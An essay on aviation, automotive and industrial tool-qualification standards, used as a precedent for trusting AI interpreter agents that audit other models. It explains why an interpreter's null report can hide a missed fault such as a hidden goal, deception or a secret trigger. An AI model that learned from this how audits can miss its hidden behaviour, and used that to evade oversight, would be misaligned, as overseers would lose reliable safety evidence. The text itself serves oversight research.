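# Software tool qualification standards as a precedent for trusting AI interpreters

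## What it means to qualify a tool, and what an AI interpreter does

In industries where faulty software can kill people, qualifying a software tool means gathering evidence that engineers can rely on it for a stated use in a stated project without checking its output in full. The aviation rules are in DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software that the standards body RTCA published in December 2011, and in a companion document on tools, DO-330. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, and makers of industrial equipment follow IEC 61508. The same problem of reliance now arises with AI interpreters, which are language-model agents that run experiments on another AI model, the target model, and report on its computations, its goals or anything it conceals. A developer may want to offer such a report as safety evidence, and sometimes the agent will have found nothing.

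### A checker that passes a bad line

Suppose a team writing flight software has a coding standard that bans testing two decimal numbers for exact equality, because rounding can make numbers that should match differ in the last digit. The team buys a code checker, a program that reads source code and is meant to list every line that breaks the standard. One line makes the banned comparison inside a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands later. This checker does not expand macros, so it lists no violations. Before the team had the checker, a colleague would have reviewed that line for the rule. The team bought the checker to save that labor, so nobody reviews the line now, and it goes into the build.

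The checker missed a fault that a programmer wrote, but it added nothing to the software. Other tools can insert errors. A code generator turns diagrams into source code, and if it translates a diagram wrongly, it puts a mistake in the aircraft's software that no programmer made. DO-178C sets stricter requirements for a tool that can insert an error than for one that can only miss one.

Even so, many tools that could insert an error need no qualification. The compiler is an example given in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an educational paper without regulatory force from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The compiler produces the code that runs on the aircraft, but projects typically leave it unqualified because they test the compiled software afterwards. Similarly, a checker's failure to flag a banned comparison matters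 only if the team has stopped reading every line for such comparisons. A reviewer who still does so has the same chance of catching the fault as before.

The user group attaches a condition for tools that can only miss errors. Somebody has to verify the output independently, which includes confirming the activity that the tool took over. Reading the checker's report can't serve as this verification, because a report that lists no violations looks the same whether the code is clean or the checker missed something. Somebody has to search the code for banned comparisons, which is the work the team bought the checker to avoid.

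If one check is dropped, a later test might still catch the bad comparison. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, a guide for tool users and vendors, describes multiple verification "filters" as one of DO-178C's main principles. But a test catches the bad comparison only if somebody happened to choose numbers that round badly. The team adopted the coding rule to avoid depending on that.

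### What qualification buys

DO-178C defines tool qualification as the process necessary to obtain certification credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system". The glossary of Airworthiness Certification Services, a consultancy, defines certification credit as an authority's acceptance that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a certification requirement. For the code checker, the requirement is a single objective in DO-178C's tables, that source code conforms to the project's standards. Pothon also uses a code checker as an example and limits the credit to that objective. With a qualified checker, the team can stop reading for coding-rule violations, but it gets no credit toward showing that the code does what the aircraft needs.

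Tool qualification sets a relative standard. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that set out the reasoning implicit in DO-178C, quotes the clause requiring a tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process it eliminates, reduces or automates. A code checker may therefore miss some violations, as long as it is at least as dependable as the engineer who used to read the code. According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage the use of automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software wrote its paper in answer to a complaint from the unmanned-aircraft community that qualification limits the tools available to them and holds back innovation.

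How much evidence a team needs depends partly on the product's criticality level, which reflects how bad a failure would be. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that in aviation the safety assessment of the whole system comes first, and the software's level follows from the severity of the failures it could cause. In the circular, the agency accepts DO-178C and DO-330 as one way, though not the only way, to show compliance. Level A is for software whose misbehavior could have the worst effects on an aircraft. The levels run down to E, which has no objectives and so never requires a qualified tool. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the most demanding, and industry has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding.

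A tool is qualified only for a specific system, whose certification plan states the intention to use it. For this reason, Pothon explains, industrial firms cannot buy a qualified tool and do no further work, as they would like to. Vendors do sell packages of qualification evidence, but the buyer still has to show that the tool suits the project's environment. Even a workstation upgrade requires an analysis of what the change affects, and a change to the tool itself requires a decision about what to verify again. A code checker, for example, is qualified in one version, on particular machines, to find particular violations in the software of one aircraft.

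"Qualification" also means different things in different standards. In IEC 61508, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software points out, it means a level of quality that a tool must have before anyone uses it, with no notion of credit. The shared concern behind the standards is a tool whose output nobody will check.

### How an AI interpreter works

Interpretability researchers try to explain what goes on inside a neural network, and have mostly done so by hand. They guess what some part of the model does, design an experiment, look at the results and guess again. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe human expertise as the bottleneck in this work. They built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 model to go through the same cycle.

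Their agent starts with a target model, a task and one component to explain. In one task, the target completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One target is GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model. Researchers had already established which 18 of its attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) are responsible for producing "Mary". The agent receives 20 example prompts, with measurements on ten of them, and then works in rounds. In each round it reviews the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses about what the head does, and requests experiments, giving a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments on the target and returns the numbers. For instance, to test whether a head responds only to acts of giving, the agent wrote a new prompt in which Sarah and Michael go to the park and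 Sarah talks to somebody. The run ends when the agent states a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. Its report briefly describes the component's function and summarizes the main evidence. Each component took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 calls to the instruments.

The instruments are standard in the field. Activation patching replaces one component's output during a run with its output from a different prompt, and shows how the model's answer changes. The logit lens converts the model's internal state partway through its layers into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match something a person can name.

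None of these instruments permanently changes the target. Patching alters a single run but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Therefore, like the code checker, an interpreter that only investigates and reports can miss a fault in the target but cannot insert one.

Haklay and colleagues tell their agent which components to examine, but someone investigating a model for safety usually won't know which ones matter. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) give their system a plain-language request, such as one for features related to Spanish, and the system does the search. One part looks for features that are active on one group of prompts and inactive on the rest. Another part tests hypotheses about what a candidate feature represents. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is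 right and 12 matched prompts that should not, runs all 24 through the target model, scores the hypothesis on seven measures and revises it where the scores are weakest. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as five, or earlier if the leading hypothesis has stopped changing and no new counterexamples turn up. In a safety-auditing trial, the user asked for a feature related to hazardous content and mentioned explosives, and the system retrieved candidate features that separated the dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

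### Positive findings and null reports

An answer like that is a positive finding that a feature exists and responds to a particular kind of text. One feature in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's experiments was first labeled as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised label, informal French in technical troubleshooting, included the language and style that the first had left out. Anyone with access to the model can test the revised label by entering informal French, then English on the same subject, and seeing whether the feature responds.

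Wrong findings come to light in the same way. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in another small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token (roughly, the previous word), a claim specific enough to measure how often it held. Haklay and colleagues' agent ran experiments that did not consistently show this, so they ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

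A null report is an interpreter's report that it found nothing of concern. It names no feature to activate and no head to run. The report can be worded identically whether the target has no fault or has one that the interpreter missed, so a reader has to check how the search was done to tell these cases apart. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system deliberately collects many candidate features, then screens them with a language model, and between 0.2% and 4.0% remain. This works well for finding a few good examples of Spanish features, but it is less suitable for establishing that a model contains nothing dangerous, because the one feature that mattered could be among the 96% or more that were screened out. The system logs its prompts, scores and interventions, so a reviewer can see what it tried, but the log can't show what the experiments it didn't run would have found.

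Safety arguments tend to rely on null reports anyway, because of what they have to prove. Engineers often present such an argument as a safety case. Under the definition that Holloway and Graydon cite, this is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For an AI model, much of what people want to establish is negative, such as that the model has no hidden goal, that it does not deceive its users, and that no secret phrase switches it into different behavior. The natural evidence for such a claim is a search that found nothing.

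Timing is another reason the safety argument is likely to rest on a report of no problems. When an interpreter finds a problem, the developer will presumably try to fix it and run the interpreter again, until it finds nothing more. Teams already use code checkers this way. Programmers correct the lines the checker lists, then give the authority the last report, which shows no violations.

The AI developer is now in the same position as the team with the macro. A miss by the interpreter does little harm if people have examined the target just as thoroughly by other means. But if nobody else looked because the interpreter reported no faults, the argument is only as good as the interpreter's ability to notice them.

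There are three views on whether tool qualification should apply to AI interpreters. The first is that the developer should qualify the interpreter by stating its purpose and target and gathering evidence that it misses few enough faults for that use. The second is that the developer should leave it unqualified and check its output by independent means, much as avionics teams do with their compilers. The third rejects the comparison with software tools. It holds that the standards assume a tool whose function somebody can write down and test, and that a general-purpose language model may not be such a tool.

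## How aviation qualifies a tool that can miss errors

In aviation, the evidence a team needs for a checking tool depends on which other checks the team gives up because of it. Section 12.2 of DO-178C contains the rules. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers without the force of policy, describes three steps. First, the team decides whether the tool needs qualification. If it does, the team determines the tool qualification level (TQL), a grade of rigor from TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5 (least demanding). The team then consults DO-330 for the objectives, activities and records for that level.

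### Why one check is not enough

A routine might compute how fast an aircraft is climbing by subtracting one altitude reading from the next and dividing by the time between them. If two readings have the same time stamp, the routine divides by zero.

People have several chances to find this fault. DO-178C has separate sections on reviewing the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements (which are detailed enough to write code from), the software architecture, the source code and the built program. The reviews are followed by tests of the compiled software, including robustness tests with abnormal inputs, and then by an analysis of what the tests covered. Reviewers may notice that the low-level requirements don't cover a time difference of zero, or that the code doesn't check for zero before dividing. A tester may think of trying two identical time stamps.

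These are the "filters" that Pothon describes, and they work because they examine different things. A crash may expose a fault that is easy to overlook in source code, and a careful reader may notice one that no test triggers.

How many errors a tool can acceptably miss depends on which checks it replaces. As a made-up example, suppose code reviewers miss one unguarded division in ten and robustness tests miss one in five. If the two kinds of oversight are unrelated, one in fifty gets past both. A tool that replaces only the reviewers can miss up to one in ten without making that overall rate worse. If the team also drops the tests because it has the tool, the tool can miss no more than one in fifty.

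DO-178C sets its standard by comparison rather than with figures like these. It requires confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the replaced process, because qualification changes where the evidence comes from. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells programming tools to avionics firms, explains that activities performed on the tool replace the systematic verification of its output. A lower standard would let a team weaken the assurance of its software just by automating part of the work, while a standard of perfection would exclude tools that do the job better than the people they replace.

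### When a team can skip qualification

According to AdaCore, a tool needs qualification when it automates, eliminates or reduces a process and nobody verifies its output. Both conditions must hold, so a project can leave its compiler unqualified if it verifies the compiler's output.

A less obvious case is the emulator, a program that imitates the aircraft's computer on an ordinary workstation so that engineers can run tests without the real hardware. It can hide an error, because a test may pass on the emulator but fail on the real processor. DO-330 addresses emulators in an appendix of frequently asked questions, which is explanatory and adds no requirements. As Pothon summarizes the answer, whether an emulator needs qualification depends on a single objective, that the compiled software is compatible with the target computer. If the team does not use its emulator tests to meet that objective,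 the emulator needs no qualification.

If the team does want credit toward that objective, it has to qualify the emulator at TQL-5 by showing that the emulator and the real computer are equivalent test environments. It may do this by running a representative set of tests on both and comparing the results. After that, it can run those tests on the emulator alone. It gets credit only for tests where the emulator reveals errors as well as the hardware does.

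### Three criteria and five levels

The previous edition of the guidance, DO-178B (1992), had two categories of tool. A development tool could inject an error into the software, and a verification tool could fail to detect one. Pothon's earlier paper, *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), describes the problems with this scheme. The names suggested functions that a tool might not have, and development tools had to meet objectives written for airborne software, which did not always make sense. Running out of stack memory, for example, has quite different consequences in flight than on a programmer's workstation.

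DO-178C replaced the categories with three criteria. Criterion 1 covers a tool that could insert an error into the airborne software. Pothon says the main, and perhaps only, examples are automatic code generators and similar tools that generate configuration files.

Criterion 3 covers a tool that can fail only by missing an error, when the team claims credit only for the material the tool works on. The code checker meets this criterion. A tool that turns test cases into step-by-step test procedures also meets it if the team claims only that the procedures are correct.

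Criterion 2 also covers a tool that could miss an error, but it applies when the team uses the tool's results to justify dropping or reducing other work. In Pothon's words, the credit extends to objectives "beyond the data directly verified by the tool".

The criterion and the software level together determine the TQL:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
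| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The rigor required to qualify a code generator increases with every step in the severity of a failure, but a code checker under criterion 3 needs the same qualification level for all software from Level A to Level D. Two things limit the risk of this for Level A software, which has to meet more objectives and, under criterion 3, still goes through all the other checks. Under criterion 2, the team gives up some of those checks. Even then, a tool that can only miss errors never needs more than TQL-4, the level a code generator needs for Level D software.

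One sentence in Pothon's 2013 guide seems to contradict the table in the FAA circular. It states that the credit claimed under "criteria 3" amounts to removing a filter, and that these tools therefore need a higher level than a classic verification tool. But the same guide describes criterion 3 as the classic use of a verification tool, and the FAA table assigns criterion 3 TQL-5 at every software level and raises only criterion 2 to TQL-4. Pothon must have meant criterion 2. The 2012 paper has the same error, so he probably carried the sentence over. He is unlikely to have misunderstood the criteria, since he co-chaired the subgroup on tool qualification in the DO-178C project, according to the biographical note in a later guide by Pothon and Ochem.

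The FAA issued its circular, AC 20-115D, on July 21, 2017, replacing a 2013 version. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its counterpart, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the same year. It has the same table and also accepts section 12.2 and DO-330 as a method for qualifying tools. The agencies harmonized the two texts as far as they could. EASA's website still carried its version in July 2026. Anyone planning a project under the FAA's rules should check whether the agency has issued a later circular.

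Like the FAA's circular, the European text is not mandatory. An applicant may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it. The FAA adds that anyone who chooses the circular's method must follow it in all applicable respects.

DO-178B also remains in use. Under both texts, a company may keep its DO-178B processes for new software, including its old way of qualifying tools, if those processes have no known deficiencies and the company has already used them for certified software at the same level or higher. Among other conditions, the company must not claim to have satisfied DO-178C. A company that is modifying older software and wants to declare it equivalent to DO-178C must reassess its tools. For a tool qualified under DO-178B as a verification tool, the old qualification process is still sufficient if the table gives TQL-5, but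 the company should requalify the tool under DO-330 if the table gives TQL-4.

A team can also argue for a lower level than the table gives. According to another of DO-330's frequently asked questions, the argument depends on how significant the claimed credit is and how likely other activities would be to detect the same errors. The team has to put the proposed level in its certification plan and work closely with the authority. DO-178B had a similar note that was hard to apply, and Pothon is not sure the new answer will be any easier to use.

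### One analyzer, two claims

DO-330 illustrates the difference between criteria 2 and 3 with a static code analyzer, a program that examines source code without running it. A project team might use such an analyzer to list every division in which the divisor could be zero and every calculation whose result could be too large for the computer to store. EASA includes both among the foreseeable sources of software error that it recommends handling during software design.

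At first the team uses the analyzer only to replace the part of the code review that looks for these two faults, and claims credit toward the objective that the source code is accurate and consistent. Reviewers stop looking for unguarded divisions, but testers still feed the compiled program identical time stamps and extreme values. This use falls under criterion 3, so the analyzer needs only TQL-5, even if the software is Level A.

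Later, the team proposes to stop running the robustness tests for division by zero and overflow, because those tests have never failed and the analyzer reports no such faults in the source code. The team would then be using the analyzer to claim credit for an objective about the compiled program, which the analyzer never examines. This use falls under criterion 2, so the analyzer needs TQL-4 for Level A or B software, but still only TQL-5 for Level C or D.

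The analyzer itself has not changed. Pothon writes that the difference between the two criteria depends on the credit claimed, "not on the tool functions". So nobody can work out a checker's qualification level by inspecting the checker. According to the FAA guide to the changes, the agency's engineers have to validate that level against how the team uses the tool and the level of the airborne software.

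The stricter level makes sense because the tests might have caught faults that the analyzer cannot detect, such as those a compiler could introduce when it translates correct source code. AdaCore discusses this problem in connection with formal methods, which use mathematical analysis to prove properties of software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some kinds of test, but it requires the analysis to be sound, meaning that it must never report that a property holds when it does not. A sound analysis therefore misses no violations of the property it covers, but AdaCore still sees a significant issue in showing that the compiler preserves what the analysis proved about the source code. One way to show this is to write the proved properties into the program as checks, run the integration tests with the checks on and again with them off, and confirm that the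 results match.

For Level A and B software, EASA recommends considering protection while the program runs, since relying on static analysis alone may not be appropriate. In the climb-rate routine, that could be a line that catches a zero time difference before the division. A team that qualified its analyzer at TQL-4 and dropped the tests might still be wise to add that line.

### What TQL-5 requires

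The committee did not intend TQL-5 to be harder to reach than the old qualification for verification tools. Under DO-178B, the team had to show that the tool met its operational requirements under normal operating conditions. Pothon explains that DO-330 keeps this level of rigor but is clearer about what the work includes. Most of the objectives are in a table devoted to the tool's user.

The team first states in the certification plan that it will use the analyzer, what credit it wants, why the tool needs qualification, and at which level. Next it writes the tool operational requirements, which describe what the project needs the tool to do. These can leave out functions the team does not use, which might include drawing diagrams of the program's structure. The team then installs the analyzer in its operational environment, meaning the computers and settings the project will use.

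The team then verifies the installed tool by running it and checking that it does what the operational requirements state. For the analyzer, the team could run it on code with known faults of each kind in the requirements and check that it lists them all.

A tool can pass verification and still be inadequate if its requirements are too narrow. DO-330 therefore adds validation. People review the operational requirements to check whether they are complete and relevant for the credit claimed. The team also runs the tool in its operational environment to check whether it meets all the project's needs, including unwritten ones.

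The code checker that did not expand macros shows why the review is necessary. Suppose its operational requirements state that it lists every equality test between decimal numbers in the text of the source files. The checker could pass every test of this requirement and still miss comparisons produced by macros, because those do not appear in the text. But the colleague who used to review the code looked at macros too. *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018), another explanatory paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, describes how reviewers under DO-330 check that the requirements cover all the work the tool will take over. A reviewer who compared the requirement with the colleague's job would see that it left out macros. The team could then find a checker that expands them, or keep a person reading the macros and claim less credit.

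The team also has to keep the tool under configuration control, which means identifying exactly which items make up the qualified tool and archiving them. Quality assurance staff confirm that the work followed the approved plans. The records required at this level are modest, though DO-330 is inconsistent about them. The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that one paragraph requires a separate tool qualification summary only for TQL-1 to TQL-4, while an annex table also lists it for TQL-5. At every level, the summary for the airborne software must include information about the tool.

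DO-330 adds an objective, applicable at all levels, that requires the team to analyze the tool's known problems for any effect on the operational requirements. If the vendor's bug list shows that the analyzer skips files above a certain size, the team needs to know whether it has any files that large. Pothon admits that this analysis may be difficult without data from the vendor, but the committee kept the objective because a known limitation might reduce the credit the team can claim. DO-178C has a similar provision for planning, and under the FAA guide, the agency's engineers check that the developer has identified the known problems and has ways to deal with them.

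None of this requires data from the tool's developer, such as the analyzer's source code, design documents or evidence of how the vendor tested it. The team can buy a commercial tool and qualify it at TQL-5 itself. Because so much of the work depends on the project, AdaCore argues that an off-the-shelf tool should be called "qualifiable" and never "qualified".

Vendors can still help with qualification. DO-330's section on commercial tools splits the operational requirements between the vendor and the user. The vendor writes the part it used to develop the tool and typically verifies the tool against that part. The user adds whatever is particular to the project, including limitations on use, and does the validation.

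In Pothon's account, none of the TQL-5 steps involves measuring how often the tool misses a fault or how often the human reviewers did. The team shows equivalence by arguing that the requirements cover the reviewers' job and that the tool meets the requirements. This is reasonable for a banned comparison or an unguarded division, since people can agree on exactly what the tool should find. But the argument is only as good as the requirements and the tests. If nobody thinks of macros at any stage, the team can complete every step and still rely on a checker that misses them.

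### What TQL-4 adds

At TQL-4, a team can no longer treat the tool as a black box. The tool must have tool requirements in addition to the user's operational requirements, and Pothon says they must describe every function implemented in the tool, whether or not the user wants it. The tool's documents must also describe its architecture in more detail, and someone must verify that the tool meets the tool requirements.

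Functions that the user never requested could interfere with the ones the user relies on. Suppose the analyzer hides repeated warnings to keep its reports short. The project did not ask for this feature, so the operational requirements do not mention it, and the tests at TQL-5 might never trigger it. The feature could then hide a warning about a real division by zero because it resembles an earlier warning. At TQL-4, the tool requirements must include the feature. DO-330 calls a requirement like this, which does not trace to anything the user needs, a derived requirement. Someone must evaluate it to check that it does not affect the functions and outputs that the operational requirements define.

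The tool requirements should also identify the ways the tool can fail and define how it responds to each, to prevent wrong output. For example, if an analyzer that reports faults runs out of memory halfway through a file, it should stop with an error message instead of reporting no faults based on the half it finished.

The team may want to automate some of this extra work, for example with a program that compares the analyzer's reports against the expected results. That program is also a tool, and it could miss an error in the analyzer. Under DO-330, a tool used to qualify another tool needs only TQL-5 if the worst it can do is miss errors, and criterion 2 does not apply to it. If it could insert an error into the tool being qualified, it needs the same level as that tool.

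In a two-year project for NASA, researchers simulated the qualification of two static-analysis tools. CodeHawk is an analysis engine, and Java PathFinder checks programs by exploring their possible states. NASA published the resulting documents to help authorities and applicants.

Most teams find TQL-4 difficult in practice because the tool's developer holds the required information. A user can write down what it needs from an analyzer, but it can't easily list every function in someone else's program or describe how the parts fit together. Pothon stresses that the committee did not choose TQL-4 to prevent people from using tools this way, and he describes two options for a team without the necessary data. DO-330 allows the team to add to the vendor's data until the objectives are met, and a record of the tool's past use may form part of the evidence. Alternatively, the team can qualify the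 analyzer at TQL-5 and claim credit only for the source code the analyzer examines, but the team would then have to keep running the robustness tests.

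## How the car and industrial standards classify tools

Suppose the team with the static analyzer were writing software for a car's brakes instead of an aircraft. It could still use the analyzer to look for unguarded divisions, but it would classify the tool under ISO 26262, where the rating depends on how likely the rest of the development process is to catch the tool's errors. A team building an emergency shutdown system for a chemical plant would follow IEC 61508. The 2010 edition classifies a tool by the kind of error it could cause, regardless of the team's other checks. The draft of the next edition takes those checks into account.

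### Tool impact and error detection in ISO 26262

Clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 contains the rules for tools. *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, describes a two-step process in which the team evaluates every tool to assign it a tool confidence level (TCL), then qualifies the tools that need it. The name is a little misleading, because a higher level requires more evidence. TCL1 requires no qualification and TCL3 requires the most.

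The level depends on two ratings. The first is tool impact (TI). The team may choose TI1 only if the tool cannot possibly put a fault into the safety-related product or fail to detect one. Otherwise, or if the team can't decide, it must choose TI2. According to Slotosch and colleagues, a team could justify TI1 by showing that no data flows from the tool to the safety-related parts of the product and that nobody uses the tool for verification.

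ISO 26262 gives code generators and code checkers the same tool impact level, TI2, whereas DO-178C and IEC 61508 put tools that can insert errors in a different class from tools that can only miss them.

Tool error detection (TD) expresses how confident the team can be that its process will prevent the tool's errors or catch them afterwards. TD1 means high confidence and TD2 means medium confidence. TD3 is for all other cases, including those where nobody checks the tool's work. The standard combines the two ratings as follows:

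| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: could insert or miss a fault | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Despite its name, the TD rating describes the process around the tool. A code checker that misses half of the banned comparisons still gets TD1 if a reviewer also reads every line for them and the team can defend its high confidence in that reviewer. The checker is then at TCL1 and needs no qualification. A much better checker would get TD3 and end up at TCL3 if the team accepted its reports without any other check. The checker's quality affects neither rating and matters only if the team has to qualify the tool.

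In ISO 26262, every tool's rating includes a grade for the strength of the other checks that could catch its errors. Slotosch and colleagues write that DO-178C's classification, by contrast, does not depend on whether the process could detect the tool's errors elsewhere. That is true of its table of levels, but aviation teams can also rely on other checks to avoid qualifying a tool, as they do with compilers, or to argue for a lower level.

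### Evaluating a small tool chain

Slotosch and colleagues, most of whom work at Validas, a German company that makes software for these evaluations, demonstrate the procedure on three tools for testing a software module. The first, a test automation tool, takes the module's source code and a file of test inputs and expected outputs. It adds instructions to the code that record which parts run, and writes a small test program to call the module. The second, a compiler, turns the modified code and the test program into an executable program. The third, a platform, is a simulator or an evaluation board that runs the executable and returns a pass or fail for each test and the record of which code ran. The test automation tool then writes a summary report.

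The team wants tests for every requirement and full modified condition/decision coverage of the code. This coverage measure requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

To evaluate its tools, the team first lists them, what it uses each one for, and the files that pass between them. It then rates the tool impact of each use. Running the tests, a verification step, is rated TI2 because an error there could hide a fault in the module. Compiling the module is also TI2, because the compiler could introduce a fault.

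For each TI2 use, the team lists potential errors, which are things that could go wrong with a tool of that type, whether or not anyone has seen them happen. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch give the example of a file compression program. "File content corrupted" is a potential error, while a concrete error would be that one version of the program corrupts files larger than four gigabytes in one of its modes. In the test tool chain, the compiler might mistranslate the module or the test program that calls it, and the test automation tool might report that the tests covered code that never ran.

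Next, the team looks for something in its process that would catch each error. If the compiler mistranslates the module, the module will very likely produce wrong outputs, and the comparison with the expected values will reveal them. But if the compiler mistranslates the test program, the comparison may not work, and a fault in the module could go undetected. Nothing in the original tool chain catches a false report of full coverage either, so the tester may not notice that some code went untested.

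A tool's level depends on its least detectable error. The unchecked coverage error gets TD3, which puts the test automation tool at TCL3. The team can either qualify the tool or change the process. Slotosch and colleagues suggest repeating the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool. If the second coverage tool finds code that the tests missed, the team will know the first report was wrong.

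This works only if the two sets of tools are unlikely to make the same mistake. Slotosch and colleagues warn that compilers for embedded systems may share a commercial parser, the component that reads the source code. A bug in the parser would then be a common cause, a single fault that makes both a tool and its check fail. If the team can rule this out and argue that the second run would almost certainly reveal the errors, it can assign TD1. The test automation tool then drops from TCL3 to TCL1 without any new evidence about its quality.

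### How well the evaluation works

Slotosch and colleagues also applied the method to a real chain of 37 automotive tools with 136 distinct uses. With only the checks already in the process, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification. The company then added checks, most of which took little extra effort. For example, one recommended check is to log every compiler call and have the user inspect the log for wrong settings. After the changes, ten of the 11 tools were at TCL1, and one, at TCL2, still needed qualification.

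The evaluation took an average of two days per tool. The researchers also tried a default classification from the literature, which rated 25 of the tools within an hour but left 12 needing qualification. Assuming ten days to qualify a tool, they estimated that the default approach would take 120 days and their own 60. The 60-day estimate includes the evaluation of only 25 tools. For all 37, the same averages give 84 days, which is still less than 120. But neither total includes the time people will spend on the added checks in every later project.

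The results also depend on the list of potential errors. Wildmoser and colleagues describe two ways to make this list. The team can consider how each function inside the tool could fail, or it can go through the tool's output files with guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong", a technique borrowed from hazard studies. For a coverage report, "too few" might lead the team to consider that the report could leave out some of the untested code.

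Wildmoser and colleagues found that analyzing functions took significantly more effort. It can still be worthwhile if the tool needs qualification, because the team then knows which functions to test. They admit that nobody can usually confirm that a list of a tool's possible errors is complete, since nobody knows how many errors the tool has. A vague entry such as "the checker fails" would cover everything but wouldn't help the team decide what check to add, while a more precise entry may leave out cases such as macros.

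The TD ratings are estimates as well. The standard sets no minimum detection rate for high confidence, so two teams with the same process could rate the same tool differently. A mistake can be serious, because a tool wrongly rated TD1 goes into use without any qualification.

### The four ISO 26262 qualification methods

A tool at TCL2 or TCL3 must be qualified by one or more of four methods. *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation by an engineer at the certification company UL Solutions, lists them as increased confidence from use, evaluation of the tool's development, validation of the tool, and development according to a safety standard.

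The method called increased confidence from use relies on the tool's record in earlier projects. Evaluating the tool's development means reviewing how the vendor built it. In validation, the team tests the tool against requirements that specify its behavior, which is close to what aviation teams do at TQL-5. The last method is mainly for vendors, who would have to follow a safety standard while writing the tool.

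ISO 26262 marks each method as recommended or highly recommended, depending on the TCL and on the criticality level of the car's software, from ASIL A to ASIL D. All four are at least recommended in every case. The table shows where the recommendation is stronger:

| Method | Highly recommended at TCL2 | Highly recommended at TCL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ASIL A, B and C | ASIL A and B |
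| Evaluation of the development process | ASIL A, B and C | ASIL A and B |
| Validation of the tool | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |
| Development according to a safety standard | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |

For less critical software, the team can rely mainly on the tool's history or the vendor's way of working. As criticality rises, the standard favors testing the tool or building it to a safety standard from the start. At TCL3, this change comes one criticality level earlier.

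A team that uses the division-by-zero analyzer for ASIL D brake software, with no other check for those faults, would therefore be expected to validate the analyzer or obtain one that the vendor developed to a safety standard. For ASIL A software, the analyzer would still be at TCL3, but a good record of use could be enough to qualify it. The ASIL changes only the choice of qualification method, because the TCL depends on the tool's impact and the team's ability to detect the tool's errors.

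### Three tool classes in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC (2010) sets requirements for the tools that teams use to develop and configure a safety-related system. Clause 7.4.4 defines three classes of off-line support tools, which help with development but cannot directly affect the system while it runs.

A T1 tool produces nothing that can contribute to the executable code, directly or indirectly. EL-Sayed's examples include text editors and requirements tools that do not generate code. T2 tools, such as static analyzers and tools that measure test coverage, support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but cannot directly create one in the executable software. A T3 tool, such as an optimizing compiler, produces output that can contribute to the executable code. The compiler might introduce an error as it rearranges a program to run faster.

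The team must justify its choice of tools in every class. For T2 and T3 tools, clause 7.4.4 also requires a specification or product documentation that clearly defines how the tool behaves and any limits on its use. The team must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool's failures could affect the executable software, and take measures against the failures it identifies. If a T2 or T3 tool generates items for the project's configuration baseline, the official record of what makes up the software, the team must also record information about the tool there.

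Only T3 tools need evidence that they conform to their specification or documentation. The team can get this evidence by validating the tool, and must document the results, including any failures. If the evidence is unavailable, the team needs effective measures to control failures of the finished system caused by faults in the tool. It could, for instance, run two versions of the code built with different compilers and have the system compare their results. Slotosch and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the requirement when they write that there is no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool.

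For a static analyzer, a T2 tool, the team must have documentation of which faults the analyzer detects, but it needs no evidence that the analyzer detects them. A team checking a chemical plant's shutdown software for unguarded divisions could meet the clause without ever running the analyzer on a program with known faults. The assessment of reliance might reveal the danger, especially if the team had stopped its other checks. The team would then have to address the danger, but the clause does not specify testing the analyzer as the remedy.

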